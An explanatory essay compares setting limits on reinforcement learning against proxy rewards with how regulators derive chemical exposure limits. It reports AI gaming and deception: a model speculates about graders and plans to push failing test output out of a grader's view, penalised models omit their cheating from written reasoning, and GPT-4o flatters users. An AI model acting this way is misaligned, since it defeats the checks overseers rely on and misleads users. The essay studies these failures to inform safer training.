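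The equation contains no threshold. A trait that correlates with reward starts to spread at the first update, but a developer may not notice for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one output in 10,000 shows the trait and each update raises its odds by 5%. After 95 updates, 1% of outputs show it. It takes 144 updates to reach 10% but only 90 more to reach 90%. This growth looks like a sudden jump on a chart of percentages, but it is a straight line on a chart of log-odds, the unit Højmark and colleagues used for their coding-style results. A developer who plots only percentages could conclude that an amount of training is safe when the trait is spreading but still too rare to detect.

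*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers confirmed in experiments that the framework holds across different training pipelines and models.

The variety of the training may matter as well as its length. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to hypothesize that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking likelier to emerge. In a made-up example of how this could happen, a model trains for 12 rounds, and each round multiplies by 2.7 the weight of every strategy that scores well in that round's environment. At the start, each trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 times the weight of a general habit of working out what the grader will reward.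 If all the rounds use one environment, the trick that works there and the general habit grow equally, so the trick keeps 1,000 times the weight. If each round uses a different environment, each trick gains once and the general habit gains 12 times, so the habit ends with about 60 times the weight of any one trick.

In the toy model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even when it was made rarer at the start. A common remedy for reward hacking is to add environments where the known tricks fail, but this also adds variety and so may favor reward-seeking reasoning. A step limit based on a narrow training run may also be too loose for a varied one.

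### Speculation about graders in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a growing tendency to speculate about graders as the most concerning trend in the model's training. Anthropic used an earlier model to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. For instance, when a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed, it speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and did not raise the problem with the user.

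Researchers also looked for thoughts about grading that the model never wrote down. They sampled tens of thousands of episodes, took the model's internal activations at 50 random points in each, and used another model to translate them into short descriptions. About 5% of episodes showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, the awareness seemed exploitative, though some of those prompts did mention grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates.

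The 5% and 0.5% figures are averages over training, so they do not show whether the awareness rose gradually or suddenly. The overt cases came relatively early, and Anthropic found no clear ones in the final model. Training may have removed the habit, or it may only have stopped the model from writing about it. Anthropic notes that unwanted behaviour was lower overall than in earlier models. It also published a review of its assessment written by another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. The review pointed out that no evaluation had specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 games its training, and Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

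The behaviour could still appear in use. In one internal session, a language model acting as a grader checked the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript and told it to keep working if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the checking script, decided the grader was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of those 400 kilobytes.

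A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, provides some evidence of growth within a single run. Højmark and colleagues report that its internal distinction between environments that are easier and harder to exploit grew over training, as did its unwritten reasoning about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the o3 study, describes such results as evidence of awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

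### Misconduct beyond the hacked task

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves when there is nothing to hack. Højmark and colleagues summarize *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) as showing that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can lead to misconduct on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Hu and colleagues say this misconduct could include deception, autonomous cyberattacks and sabotage of research.

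One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable there. The model may still generalize badly, but the instruction narrows the gap between what developers ask for and what they reward. If that is why the remedy works, the same number of hacks can do more or less harm depending on the instructions, and a limit on hacking holds only for the prompts under which a developer measured it.

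How much hacking a developer can tolerate also depends on when wider misconduct starts. If it starts only once hacking is common, a little hacking is tolerable, but if the two start together, the tolerable amount is close to zero. Developers can tell which happens only by testing for both at the same checkpoints.

Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas they had not trained on. More reinforcement learning is therefore not harmful in itself, and a cap on its total amount would also restrict this kind of training.

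### Choosing the harm

A developer could set a limit for each harm and follow the lowest, but the harms are not equally serious or easy to detect. Falling quality tends to show up in ordinary use, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seeking and related models pose some of the same catastrophic risks as models that scheme towards long-term goals. It argues that they are more likely to arise than schemers but easier to defend against, partly because a reward-seeker seeks only the reward for its current actions.

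The strongest reason to put reward-seeking first is that it makes tests for other harms unreliable. When the o3 checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late one broke its promise 9% of the time and the early one 24%. A developer who ran only this test would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. But when the checkpoints believed the opposite, the late one broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one.

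Four ordered checkpoints from one run are too few to support a numeric limit on reward-seeking. A developer can still measure the gap in the grader's favour during training and pause to investigate if it grows. Højmark and colleagues suggest using the gap as an early warning but have not yet validated it for this. Their full design would need 360 fine-tuned models to produce a curve with ten points. Using one style choice and one pairing would reduce that to 20, but the developer would not know whether the result depended on that choice.

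## How do developers choose their limits today?

Developers who publish their training settings have mostly chosen them by trying several values and keeping the one that produced the best model. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives a KL penalty weight of 0.02. People rated the model's answers highest at weights of about 0.01 to 0.02, so OpenAI set the penalty roughly where measured quality peaked, with no deliberate safety margin.

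Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made the model worse at public benchmarks such as reading comprehension. When the researchers raised the penalty weight on a small model to 2.0, a hundred times the default, benchmark scores stayed below their original level and the reward dropped sharply. Mixing pretraining text back into training recovered most of the lost performance.

In *Llama 2* (2023), a report on its open-weight chat models, Meta says the penalty is meant to keep training stable and to prevent high reward-model scores that human raters would not give. Meta used a weight of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, but did not explain why the larger models got half the weight. It also rescaled the reward scores to balance them against the penalty, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training.

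| Model | KL penalty weight | Length of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 500 rounds of 512 answers |
| Llama 2 | 0.01 or 0.005 | 200 to 400 rounds of 512 answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | 10,400 steps of 512 answers |

The penalty weights in the table are not directly comparable, because the rewards have different scales and the algorithms apply the penalty differently. The training lengths are not directly comparable either, because the number of updates per round differs. OpenAI and Meta split each round into eight batches and updated the model after each one, so 400 rounds of Llama 2 training included 3,200 updates. DeepSeek's 400 steps used the same number of answers but included only 400 updates.

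A penalty weight that works with one reward model can fail with another. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. As the penalty shrank, overall performance dropped a lot with the smaller reward model, while the larger one still worked with a weaker penalty. The best weight also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, were highest at the weakest penalty, but scores on mathematics problems fell. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so a developer who tuned the penalty on AlpacaEval 2 would have been checking them against the same model that supplied those preferences.

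### DeepSeek's cap on preference rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek set a separate limit for the reward it trusted least. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the R1 reasoning model with two kinds of reward. Programs checked answers in mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek kept reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models would have taken more compute.

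In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps because, according to its paper, more steps with this signal may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps using only checkable rewards.

The evidence is a single plot in an appendix. Over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rises while the model's pass rate on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, falls. The pass rate axis runs only from 28% to 36%, so the decline is at most eight percentage points. In the appendix, DeepSeek does not explain how it chose 400 steps based on this plot. The plot also shows a decline in coding, which the helpfulness model was not meant to measure, and does not show when helpfulness itself began to decline.

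R1 did well under the cap. During the last stage its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, although that stage also rewarded correct code. Its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain is weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on comparisons that another of its models made using ArenaHard's prompt format.

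The KL penalty did little to limit R1's total movement. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model, which reset the measured KL to zero, to let the model explore further over thousands of steps. With about 25 resets, R1-Zero could move far from its starting point while staying close to each successive reference. If R1's last stage kept the same schedule, one reset came 100 steps before the end, during the preference training. A KL figure from such a run can't be interpreted unless the developer also states which reference it used.

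### Why some recipes drop the penalty

DeepSeek later treated the strength of the KL penalty as a setting to tune. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in mathematics. The company also corrected a bias in its KL estimate, so the same penalty weight may restrain a model differently than before.

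For its next model, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists separately, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then combined them into a single student model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the formula for this step, in which the student minimizes a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. This pulls the student towards models that have already been optimized for their rewards, so it doesn't protect against any reward exploits the specialists have learned.

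Memory can also determine which limits developers use. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the KL penalty because the model and its reference policy did not both fit on the two graphics processors available. It kept a clip, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing an output's probability. A clip slows the model's movement from one update to the next but does not limit how far it moves over a whole run.

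Removing the penalty can also break training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard algorithm without a penalty collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, and errors grew as training went on. The penalty that prevented this kept the model from drifting too far from the version that had just generated the training data while it reused that data. A penalty that keeps the model near its starting point serves a different purpose.

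A strong penalty also has drawbacks. *ARMOR* (2026) tested penalties at the stage where overoptimization begins, using the best model so far as the reference, and found that none made training both stable and productive. At a weight of 1.0, the penalty discouraged all changes alike, including useful ones.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains why a penalty may preserve hacking. The answers that pass an automatic check include both correct answers and hacks, and a strong penalty keeps the share of hacks close to the starting model's. This helps only if further training would increase that share. In one experiment, training was reducing the share of hacks, and raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

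### Targets for KL

Some developers set a KL target and let software adjust the penalty to reach it. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) trained small Llama models for 1,000 steps with a target of 0.03. The software multiplied the penalty weight by 1.5 whenever KL rose above 0.036 and divided it by 1.5 whenever KL fell below 0.024, keeping the weight between 0.02 and 0.15. Five increases would take the weight from its minimum to its maximum, and KL could then keep rising without any further increase in the weight, so the target is not a hard cap.

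*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) used a target of 3.0, a hundred times the 0.03 target, in runs of 170 to 180 steps. The difference may come mostly from units. If 3.0 is the total for a 200-token answer, the longest allowed, it works out to 0.015 per token, which is stricter than 0.03 if that target is a per-token average.

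### Thresholds that save compute

Automated searches for training settings also use KL limits. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to search for a good combination of learning rate, KL penalty weight and four other settings. The program tried penalty weights between 0.0005 and 0.005 on a small model to maximize accuracy on tasks such as school mathematics. To save time, it abandoned a trial if KL grew too quickly for several steps in a row, or if the training reward fell too quickly or stayed at zero.

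Chen and colleagues chose the KL rule because fast KL growth tends to make training unstable or leave it stuck at a poor solution. They set strict thresholds to avoid abandoning promising trials. In one test, early stopping raised accuracy from 86.4% to 88.2% within the same time budget, because abandoning some trials left more time for others.

The same rule would guard poorly against overoptimization because it tests how fast KL grows, not how large it is. A KL that grew by 1% at every step would never trigger a 2% threshold, yet after 500 steps it would be about 145 times as large. The two reward rules stop runs whose reward is falling or stuck at zero, but the reward usually rises when a model has found an exploit.

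*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses another threshold that developers set for stability. A few extreme outputs can make an estimate of KL very noisy, so developers often clip the logarithm of each output's likelihood ratio at some value τ. Tang and colleagues choose τ by weighing the noise that clipping removes against the error it introduces.

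Clipping weakens the penalty on the outputs whose probabilities have changed most. With τ = 5, the penalty is the same for an output that has become a million times likelier as for one that has become 148 times likelier. Clipping may be a sensible way to stabilize training, but it removes the extra penalty for making a rare failure common.

### A side effect on written reasoning

A KL penalty can make reward hacking harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of hacking. Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on coding problems it could almost never solve honestly. They told it about three ways to cheat the tests and asked it not to use them. It learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty, but in all three runs with a penalty, it was less likely to mention the cheating in its written reasoning. A Qwen model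 often didn't mention its cheating even without a penalty, and almost never mentioned it with one.

This probably happens because the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the code. Reasoning about how to cheat is unusual for the reference policy, so writing it raises KL. If the model can cheat without that reasoning, leaving it out lowers the penalty without reducing reward. The penalty had this effect even though the KL term made up only about 2% to 3% of the training loss. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the code, the rate of misleading reasoning fell by about half.

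These experiments are preliminary, and the cheats were simple enough for the models to use without much thought. The experiments also showed a trade-off, because the models that reasoned openly about cheating behaved worse in separate tests of misconduct. A developer who tightens a KL penalty to prevent hacking should at least check whether its monitor still catches the remaining hacks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

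OpenAI's best-documented failure with a proxy reward involved no published numeric limit. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The sycophantic new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 and published accounts of the failure on April 29 and May 2.

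OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second account, it said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they had probably made the problem worse. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memory, and OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

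Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically mention sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account names the person or committee that made the decision.

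The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both depended on whether people liked an answer at the time. A model that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both. The testers' impressions were more independent of the reward, but they weren't numerical, and OpenAI gave them less weight.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable or inappropriate personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and offer some users an optional early trial. These changes affect the decision to release a model, but OpenAI announced no cap on the weight of user ratings in the reward or on how long a model is trained against them.

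### What outsiders can learn about closed models

OpenAI's two accounts give much detail on how it decided to release the update but no KL figure, step count or reward weights. Its InstructGPT figures date from 2022 and are of little use for judging its current models. Other disclosures have similar gaps. For example, the study of o3's training omits step counts and KL figures.

If a developer publishes the weights of both the final model and the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, outsiders can estimate the KL divergence between the two. With a closed model, they would need the developer to supply output probabilities from both, including a checkpoint it may never have released.

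People can still test how a closed model behaves, and ChatGPT's users noticed the sycophancy within days. But they cannot tell from a model's behaviour whether the developer trained for too long, chose a bad reward or used poor data. Good behaviour does not show that the developer had a sound limit either, because the developer may have trained well past the best point and then released an earlier checkpoint.

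## How do regulators turn dose-response data into an exposure limit?

Regulators of chemicals work from a curve of harm against dose. They deliberately set limits far below the doses at which experiments show harm, a margin OpenAI did not leave when it set InstructGPT's penalty. For effects other than cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls its limit on daily intake a reference dose. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) defines this as the estimated daily dose that people, including sensitive groups, can take in for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The estimate is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. Reference doses are usually given in milligrams of the chemical per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg/day).

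The method assumes that a harmless dose exists. For example, many liver cells do the same job, so a chemical may have to destroy a large share of them before a person becomes ill. The dose at which harm begins varies from person to person, and regulators generally try to keep exposure below the lowest such threshold in the population.

In 1993 EPA wrote the calculation as

reference dose = NOAEL / (UF × MF).

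The NOAEL is a dose taken from an experiment. UF is the product of several uncertainty factors, each of which accounts for a named gap in the evidence. MF is a modifying factor that assessors chose by judgment.

### From an experiment to a reference dose

Assessors first choose the critical effect, which is the harm that appears at the lowest dose. They assume that preventing it will prevent the others. They prefer studies of people, but few chemicals have good human data, so they usually rely on animal studies. If no species is clearly the best model for people, they use the most sensitive one.

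The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is the highest dose in the experiment that causes no significant increase in harm compared with undosed animals. The lowest-observed-adverse-effect level, or LOAEL, is the lowest dose that does cause a significant increase. EPA illustrates both with an invented chemical given to rats for 90 days, with 250 rats at each dose.

| Dose (mg/kg/day) | Result |
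|---|---|
| 0 | No adverse effects |
| 1 | No significant difference from undosed rats |
| 5 | 2% less weight gain, raised liver enzymes, heavier livers relative to body weight |
| 25 | 20% less weight gain, enlarged and fatty livers |

The 2% difference in weight gain is statistically significant, but EPA does not consider it biologically important. The NOAEL is therefore 5 and the LOAEL is 25. Toxicologists can disagree about what counts as adverse. One who considered the raised enzymes early liver damage would choose a NOAEL of 1, which would make the limit one-fifth as high.

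EPA then applies a factor of 10 for the difference between rats and people, another for differences among people, and a third because 90 days is much shorter than a lifetime. It sets the modifying factor at 0.8 because the rat groups were large. The reference dose is 5 / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.006 mg/kg/day. If 25 had been the lowest dose tested, EPA would have had only a LOAEL. A fourth factor of 10 would then have raised the divisor to 8,000 and lowered the reference dose to 0.003.

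In the example, people are expected to take in 0.01 mg/kg/day, which is above the reference dose but does not automatically lead to a ban. The NOAEL is still 500 times the expected intake, a ratio called the margin of exposure. The official who sets the legal limit considers this margin along with the quality of the data, the chemical's benefits and the wording of the law.

### Benchmark doses

A NOAEL depends on the experiment as well as the chemical. Suppose a dose harms 5% of rats, and undosed rats never suffer the same harm. A group of 10 dosed rats has a 60% chance of showing no cases, compared with 8% for a group of 50. Small studies therefore tend to produce higher NOAELs and looser limits. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, note that some NOAELs correspond to effects as large as 25%.

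The benchmark dose is the usual answer to this criticism. Assessors choose a small response, such as harm in an extra 10% of animals, and fit a curve to the results at every dose. The benchmark dose is the dose at which the curve reaches that response, and assessors use the lower end of its confidence interval as the point of departure. A larger study tends to justify a higher limit because it narrows the confidence interval. For example, if the benchmark dose were 12 mg/kg/day with a lower bound of 8, using four times as many animals would raise the lower bound to about 9.8, assuming the same pattern of results.

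The chosen response is above zero, however. EPA's *A Review of the Reference Dose and Reference Concentration Processes* (2002) explains that most long-term animal studies, with about 50 animals per group, cannot reliably detect effects much below 10%. Large, high-quality human studies may detect effects of 1% to 5%. The agency's panel could not agree on whether a benchmark dose based on a response above 10% needs an extra factor to reduce the risk.

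EPA applied this method to human data when it set its limit for methylmercury, which people take in mainly by eating fish. Studies in the Faroe Islands and New Zealand had linked exposure before birth to poorer performance on tests of abilities such as memory and attention, while a study in the Seychelles had found no link. For each test, assessors took the lower bound of the benchmark dose at a 5% response, converted it from mercury in umbilical cord blood to daily intake, and divided by 10. Most of the results came to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per day, and EPA considered this agreement strong support for its limit. Rounding accounts for some of the agreement, since the unrounded results ranged from about 0.045 to 0.19. An analysis combining all three studies gave 0.06, which EPA listed as 0.1.

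### The evidence for each uncertainty factor

*Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2026) gives the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) current defaults, which differ from the EPA values described in 1993 and 2002.

| Gap in the evidence | EPA | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 10 | 10 |
| Differences among people | 10 | 10 |
| 90-day study to lifelong exposure | 10 | 2 |
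| LOAEL to NOAEL | 10 | The ratio between neighbouring doses in the study |
| Missing types of study | Often 3 or 10 | Case by case |

Body size explains part of the difference between animals and people, since small animals usually clear a chemical faster for their weight. In 2002 EPA's panel suggested that assessors could estimate this part as

(human weight / animal weight)^(1/4),

which is about 7 for a mouse, 4 for a rat and 2 for a rabbit. A further factor of about 3 would allow for differences in how strongly tissues react. The total would then be about 21 for a mouse study and 6 for a rabbit study, so a default of 10 may be too low for one and too high for the other.

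EPA cites Renwick and Lazarus, who concluded in 1998 that a factor of 10 for differences among people would protect more than 99% of the population. EPA's panel noted that such evaluations had not specifically considered children. Other studies that included children and the elderly found 10 sufficient in most cases, but genetic differences can sometimes make people's sensitivity vary by more than a factor of 10. EPA had reduced this factor in only 15 of 392 reference values. It used a factor of 1 in three cases where it had specific data on the vulnerable group, such as infants exposed to nitrate.

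The evidence on study length favours a smaller factor than EPA's. Bennekou and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 pesticide evaluations in which the NOAEL from a 90-day rat study was typically 2.5 times the one from a long-term study. Rats eat less relative to their weight as they grow, so the same concentration in their feed gives them a smaller dose, which explains part of the gap. Other analyses found typical ratios between 1 and 2. EFSA therefore uses 2, provided that the short study measured the relevant effects and that the chemical does not build up in the body. But this factor is close to the average, and the ratio was above 5.1 for a quarter of the pesticides in the rat analysis.

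The choice of factors matters in EPA's invented example. EFSA's factors would give a divisor of 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 and a limit of 0.025 mg/kg/day, four times EPA's. The expected intake of 0.01 mg/kg/day would then be below the limit instead of above it.

The ratio of LOAEL to NOAEL mostly reflects how far apart the experimenters set their doses. In 90-day studies from an EPA database, the typical ratio was 4.2 to 5.4, but it was only 2.6 to 2.8 when neighbouring doses were no more than fourfold apart. EFSA therefore uses the study's own dose spacing when it cannot calculate a benchmark dose.

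When studies are missing, a more sensitive effect may have gone undetected. EPA often applies a factor of 3 if it lacks either a study of exposure before birth or a two-generation reproduction study, and may apply 10 if it lacks both.

A limit set with a total factor of 1,000 can be less than a thousand times below a dose that harms people. According to *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, only the factors for differences among people and for starting from a LOAEL reduce the projected risk. The others are estimates of what a missing study would have found. If people are ten times as sensitive as rats, for example, a tenfold factor for that difference adds no safety margin.

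The factors also overlap, and a large total shows that assessors know very little. In 2002 EPA's panel recommended a maximum total of 3,000 and advised against setting a reference dose when four or more gaps each need a full factor of 10. The LOAEL version of the 1993 example has four such gaps, so under this advice EPA would not use it to set a limit. The panel also recommended dropping the modifying factor, which EPA had used in only seven reference values.

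Large total factors remain common elsewhere. *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan* examined 46 assessments and found a total factor of 1,000 in 45.7% of them and 100 in 17.4%.

### How firm the limit is

EPA's assessors finish by rating their confidence in the reference dose as high, medium or low. High confidence means they don't expect new data to change the number much, for instance because several species and types of study gave consistent results. Low confidence means the data are limited or poor and new data could change the number.

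Critics object that a single number looks more precise than the evidence allows. EPA agreed that people should not regard every dose below the limit as safe or every dose above it as harmful. Rounding reduces the apparent precision only a little. EFSA rounds a limit to one significant figure if that changes it by less than 10%, and otherwise to two, so it would report 0.268 as 0.27 even though the uncertainty may be tenfold.

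### Where the factor of 100 came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 1954 that regulators divide the highest dose without observed effects in animals by 100. In a discussion with Fitzhugh and other former colleagues for FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980), Geoffrey Woodard remembered a colleague's list of about 300 chemicals, on which the doses for animals and people differed about tenfold on average. Multiplying that by another 10 for safety gave 100.

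Woodard also suggested that they "got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh replied that this was probably part of it. Bert Vos recalled that 100 had seemed so extravagant that they could hardly be wrong by more than that. If Woodard's account of the list is right, the first factor of 10 corrected for the average chemical's gap, so the second had to cover chemicals with larger gaps as well as differences among people.

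An international committee on food additives took up the factor of 100 in the late 1950s. According to Martin and colleagues, the committee intended it to cover differences between species, human illness, errors in estimating intake, and the possibility that additives would strengthen one another's effects. Regulators later reinterpreted it as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences between people, and no longer meant it to cover mixtures. In 1981 an international meeting on pesticide residues decided not to change the method for mixtures, partly because the possible combinations were unlimited and the data scarce.

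Later data gave the factor some support, and FDA still often uses it for food additives. Bennekou and colleagues want an international expert group to re-examine its scientific basis. EFSA has kept the factor for now because it is used worldwide and changing it would need international agreement.

### Replacing a default with data

Assessors can divide each of the two factors of 10 into one part for how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a chemical, and another for how strongly the tissues react to it. EFSA uses 4.0 × 2.5 for differences between species and 3.16 × 3.16 for differences among people. Assessors can then replace any part with a measured value.

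For example, if measurements show that people clear a chemical half as fast as rats, a factor of 2 can replace the 4.0, and the total factor falls from 100 to 50. For chemicals that build up in the body, EFSA sometimes compares the amounts in human and animal bodies directly. It then drops the 4.0, which leaves a total factor of 25.

Data can also raise a factor. Cats are poor at clearing chemicals that the body removes by glucuronidation, so EFSA may add a factor of 5 when it assesses the risk of these chemicals to cats.

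The defaults for these smaller parts also rest on little evidence. Andrew Renwick, who proposed the division, used data on six drugs and an artificial sweetener in healthy adults to set the allowance for differences in how people process chemicals, Martin and colleagues report. Renwick wanted the parts to multiply to 100 so that regulators would not have to reassess every chemical. In 2002 EPA warned that few chemicals had enough data to replace the defaults, and that the available data often depended on a chemical's economic importance.

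### Distributions in place of single factors

Another criticism is that multiplying cautious factors is far too cautious, because a chemical is unlikely to be a bad case in every respect. In an invented example, the true ratio for each of three gaps is typically 3 and is below 10 for 95% of chemicals. If the ratios are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, their product is typically 27 and is below about 220 for 95% of chemicals. Dividing by 1,000 would cover 99.8%.

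Martin and colleagues reply that the default factors of 10 were never worst-case values. Renwick had called them adequate, and the result of combining them depends on the distributions chosen. If 10 were only the typical ratio for each of the three gaps, dividing by 1,000 would not be enough for half of all chemicals.

In 2014, the World Health Organization's chemical safety programme published a method that replaces each factor with a distribution, and Weihsueh Chiu and Wout Slob developed it further in a 2015 paper. Assessors must first state what size of effect matters and what share of people may suffer it. They then combine the uncertainties in the benchmark dose and in each adjustment. This gives a range for the dose at which, say, 1% of people would suffer the effect, and a regulator can use the lower end as the limit.

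With the invented ratios above and a point of departure of 5 mg/kg/day, the central estimate of the human dose would be about 0.19 mg/kg/day and the lower 95% bound about 0.023. Dividing 5 by three factors of 10 would give 0.005. These calculations ignore any uncertainty in the point of departure. A regulator can see from the range how much of the gap between 5 and the limit comes from the expected differences and how much from uncertainty about them.

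The method depends on reasonable distributions, but the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, caution that the accuracy of uncertainty factors is largely unknown. Regulators have no legally binding definition of "appreciable risk". Martin and colleagues describe one proposal under which regulators would have to be 95% confident that a limit harms fewer than 1 in 100,000 people in the general population, or 1 in 1,000 in a sensitive group. Animal experiments are far too small to check such rates directly, so assessors must extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. As of October 2026, EFSA's scientists were still recommending that the agency investigate probabilistic methods.

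### When regulators assume there is no safe dose

For many carcinogens, regulators assume there is no threshold. A few molecular changes in a single cell could start a cancer, so even a tiny dose may add a small risk. Under this assumption, dividing a dose by an uncertainty factor cannot reduce the risk to zero.

Regulators instead estimate how steeply the risk rises with dose. EXTOXNET's *Dose-Response Assessment* describes this slope as the measure of a carcinogen's potency. If a human-equivalent dose of 5 mg/kg/day causes tumours in an extra 10% of those exposed, a straight line from that point down to zero has a slope of 0.02 per mg/kg/day. A regulator willing to accept a lifetime risk of one in a million would set the limit at 0.00005 mg/kg/day, which is a hundred times stricter than the limit from dividing 5 by 1,000.

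The straight line is also an assumption. Martin and colleagues point out that many curves without a threshold fit the same experimental results equally well but predict very different risks at low doses. Knowing how a chemical causes cancer may give scientists reason to assume a threshold. In one of EPA's hypothetical examples, a chemical causes liver tumours only through prolonged damage to cells, so the agency sets an ordinary reference value that also covers the tumours.

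Some researchers have proposed using a straight line for other harms. Even if a harmless dose exists, no experiment can locate it exactly.

### The TGN1412 trial

Uncertainty factors cannot correct for a harm that the test animals cannot develop. In March 2006, doctors at Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men an experimental antibody called TGN1412. It activated T cells, a type of immune cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, 500 times the men's dose of 0.1 mg/kg. Within about 90 minutes, all six men had a severe inflammatory reaction. Their organs later began to fail, but all six survived after intensive care.

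The dose was well below the limit that the usual rules would have set. FDA's method for choosing a first human dose adjusts the animal NOAEL for body size, which converts 50 mg/kg in a monkey to about 16 mg/kg in a person, and then normally divides by at least 10. This would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg, sixteen times the dose the men received.

Later research traced the difference to a group of memory T cells that carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys used for testing. The antibody could not activate these cells in the monkeys, so the NOAEL contained no information about the reaction. A larger uncertainty factor might have prevented the injuries, but the monkey data gave no basis for choosing one.

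The British government appointed an expert group, led by Gordon Duff, which reported later that year. For high-risk drugs, the group recommended also estimating the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, using evidence such as tests on human cells and calculations of how many receptors the drug would occupy. It said developers should normally use the lowest starting dose if different methods gave different results. The European Medicines Agency included this approach in its 2007 guidance.

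The new approach would have led to a much lower dose. Estimates made after the trial suggest that 0.1 mg/kg was enough to occupy about 90% of the CD28 receptors. Under a simple model of binding, a dose 81 times lower, or about 0.001 mg/kg, would occupy 10%.

The expert group also recommended giving such a drug to one volunteer first and waiting before treating the next. In London the doctors had started the doses about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before the first reactions were clear.

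## Can an exposure limit be derived for a reward signal?

A developer could derive a limit the way toxicologists do, by finding the amount of optimization at which harm begins and dividing it by a factor for each gap in the evidence. No published work appears to do this for a proxy reward, and nobody has tried the derivation below on a real training run.

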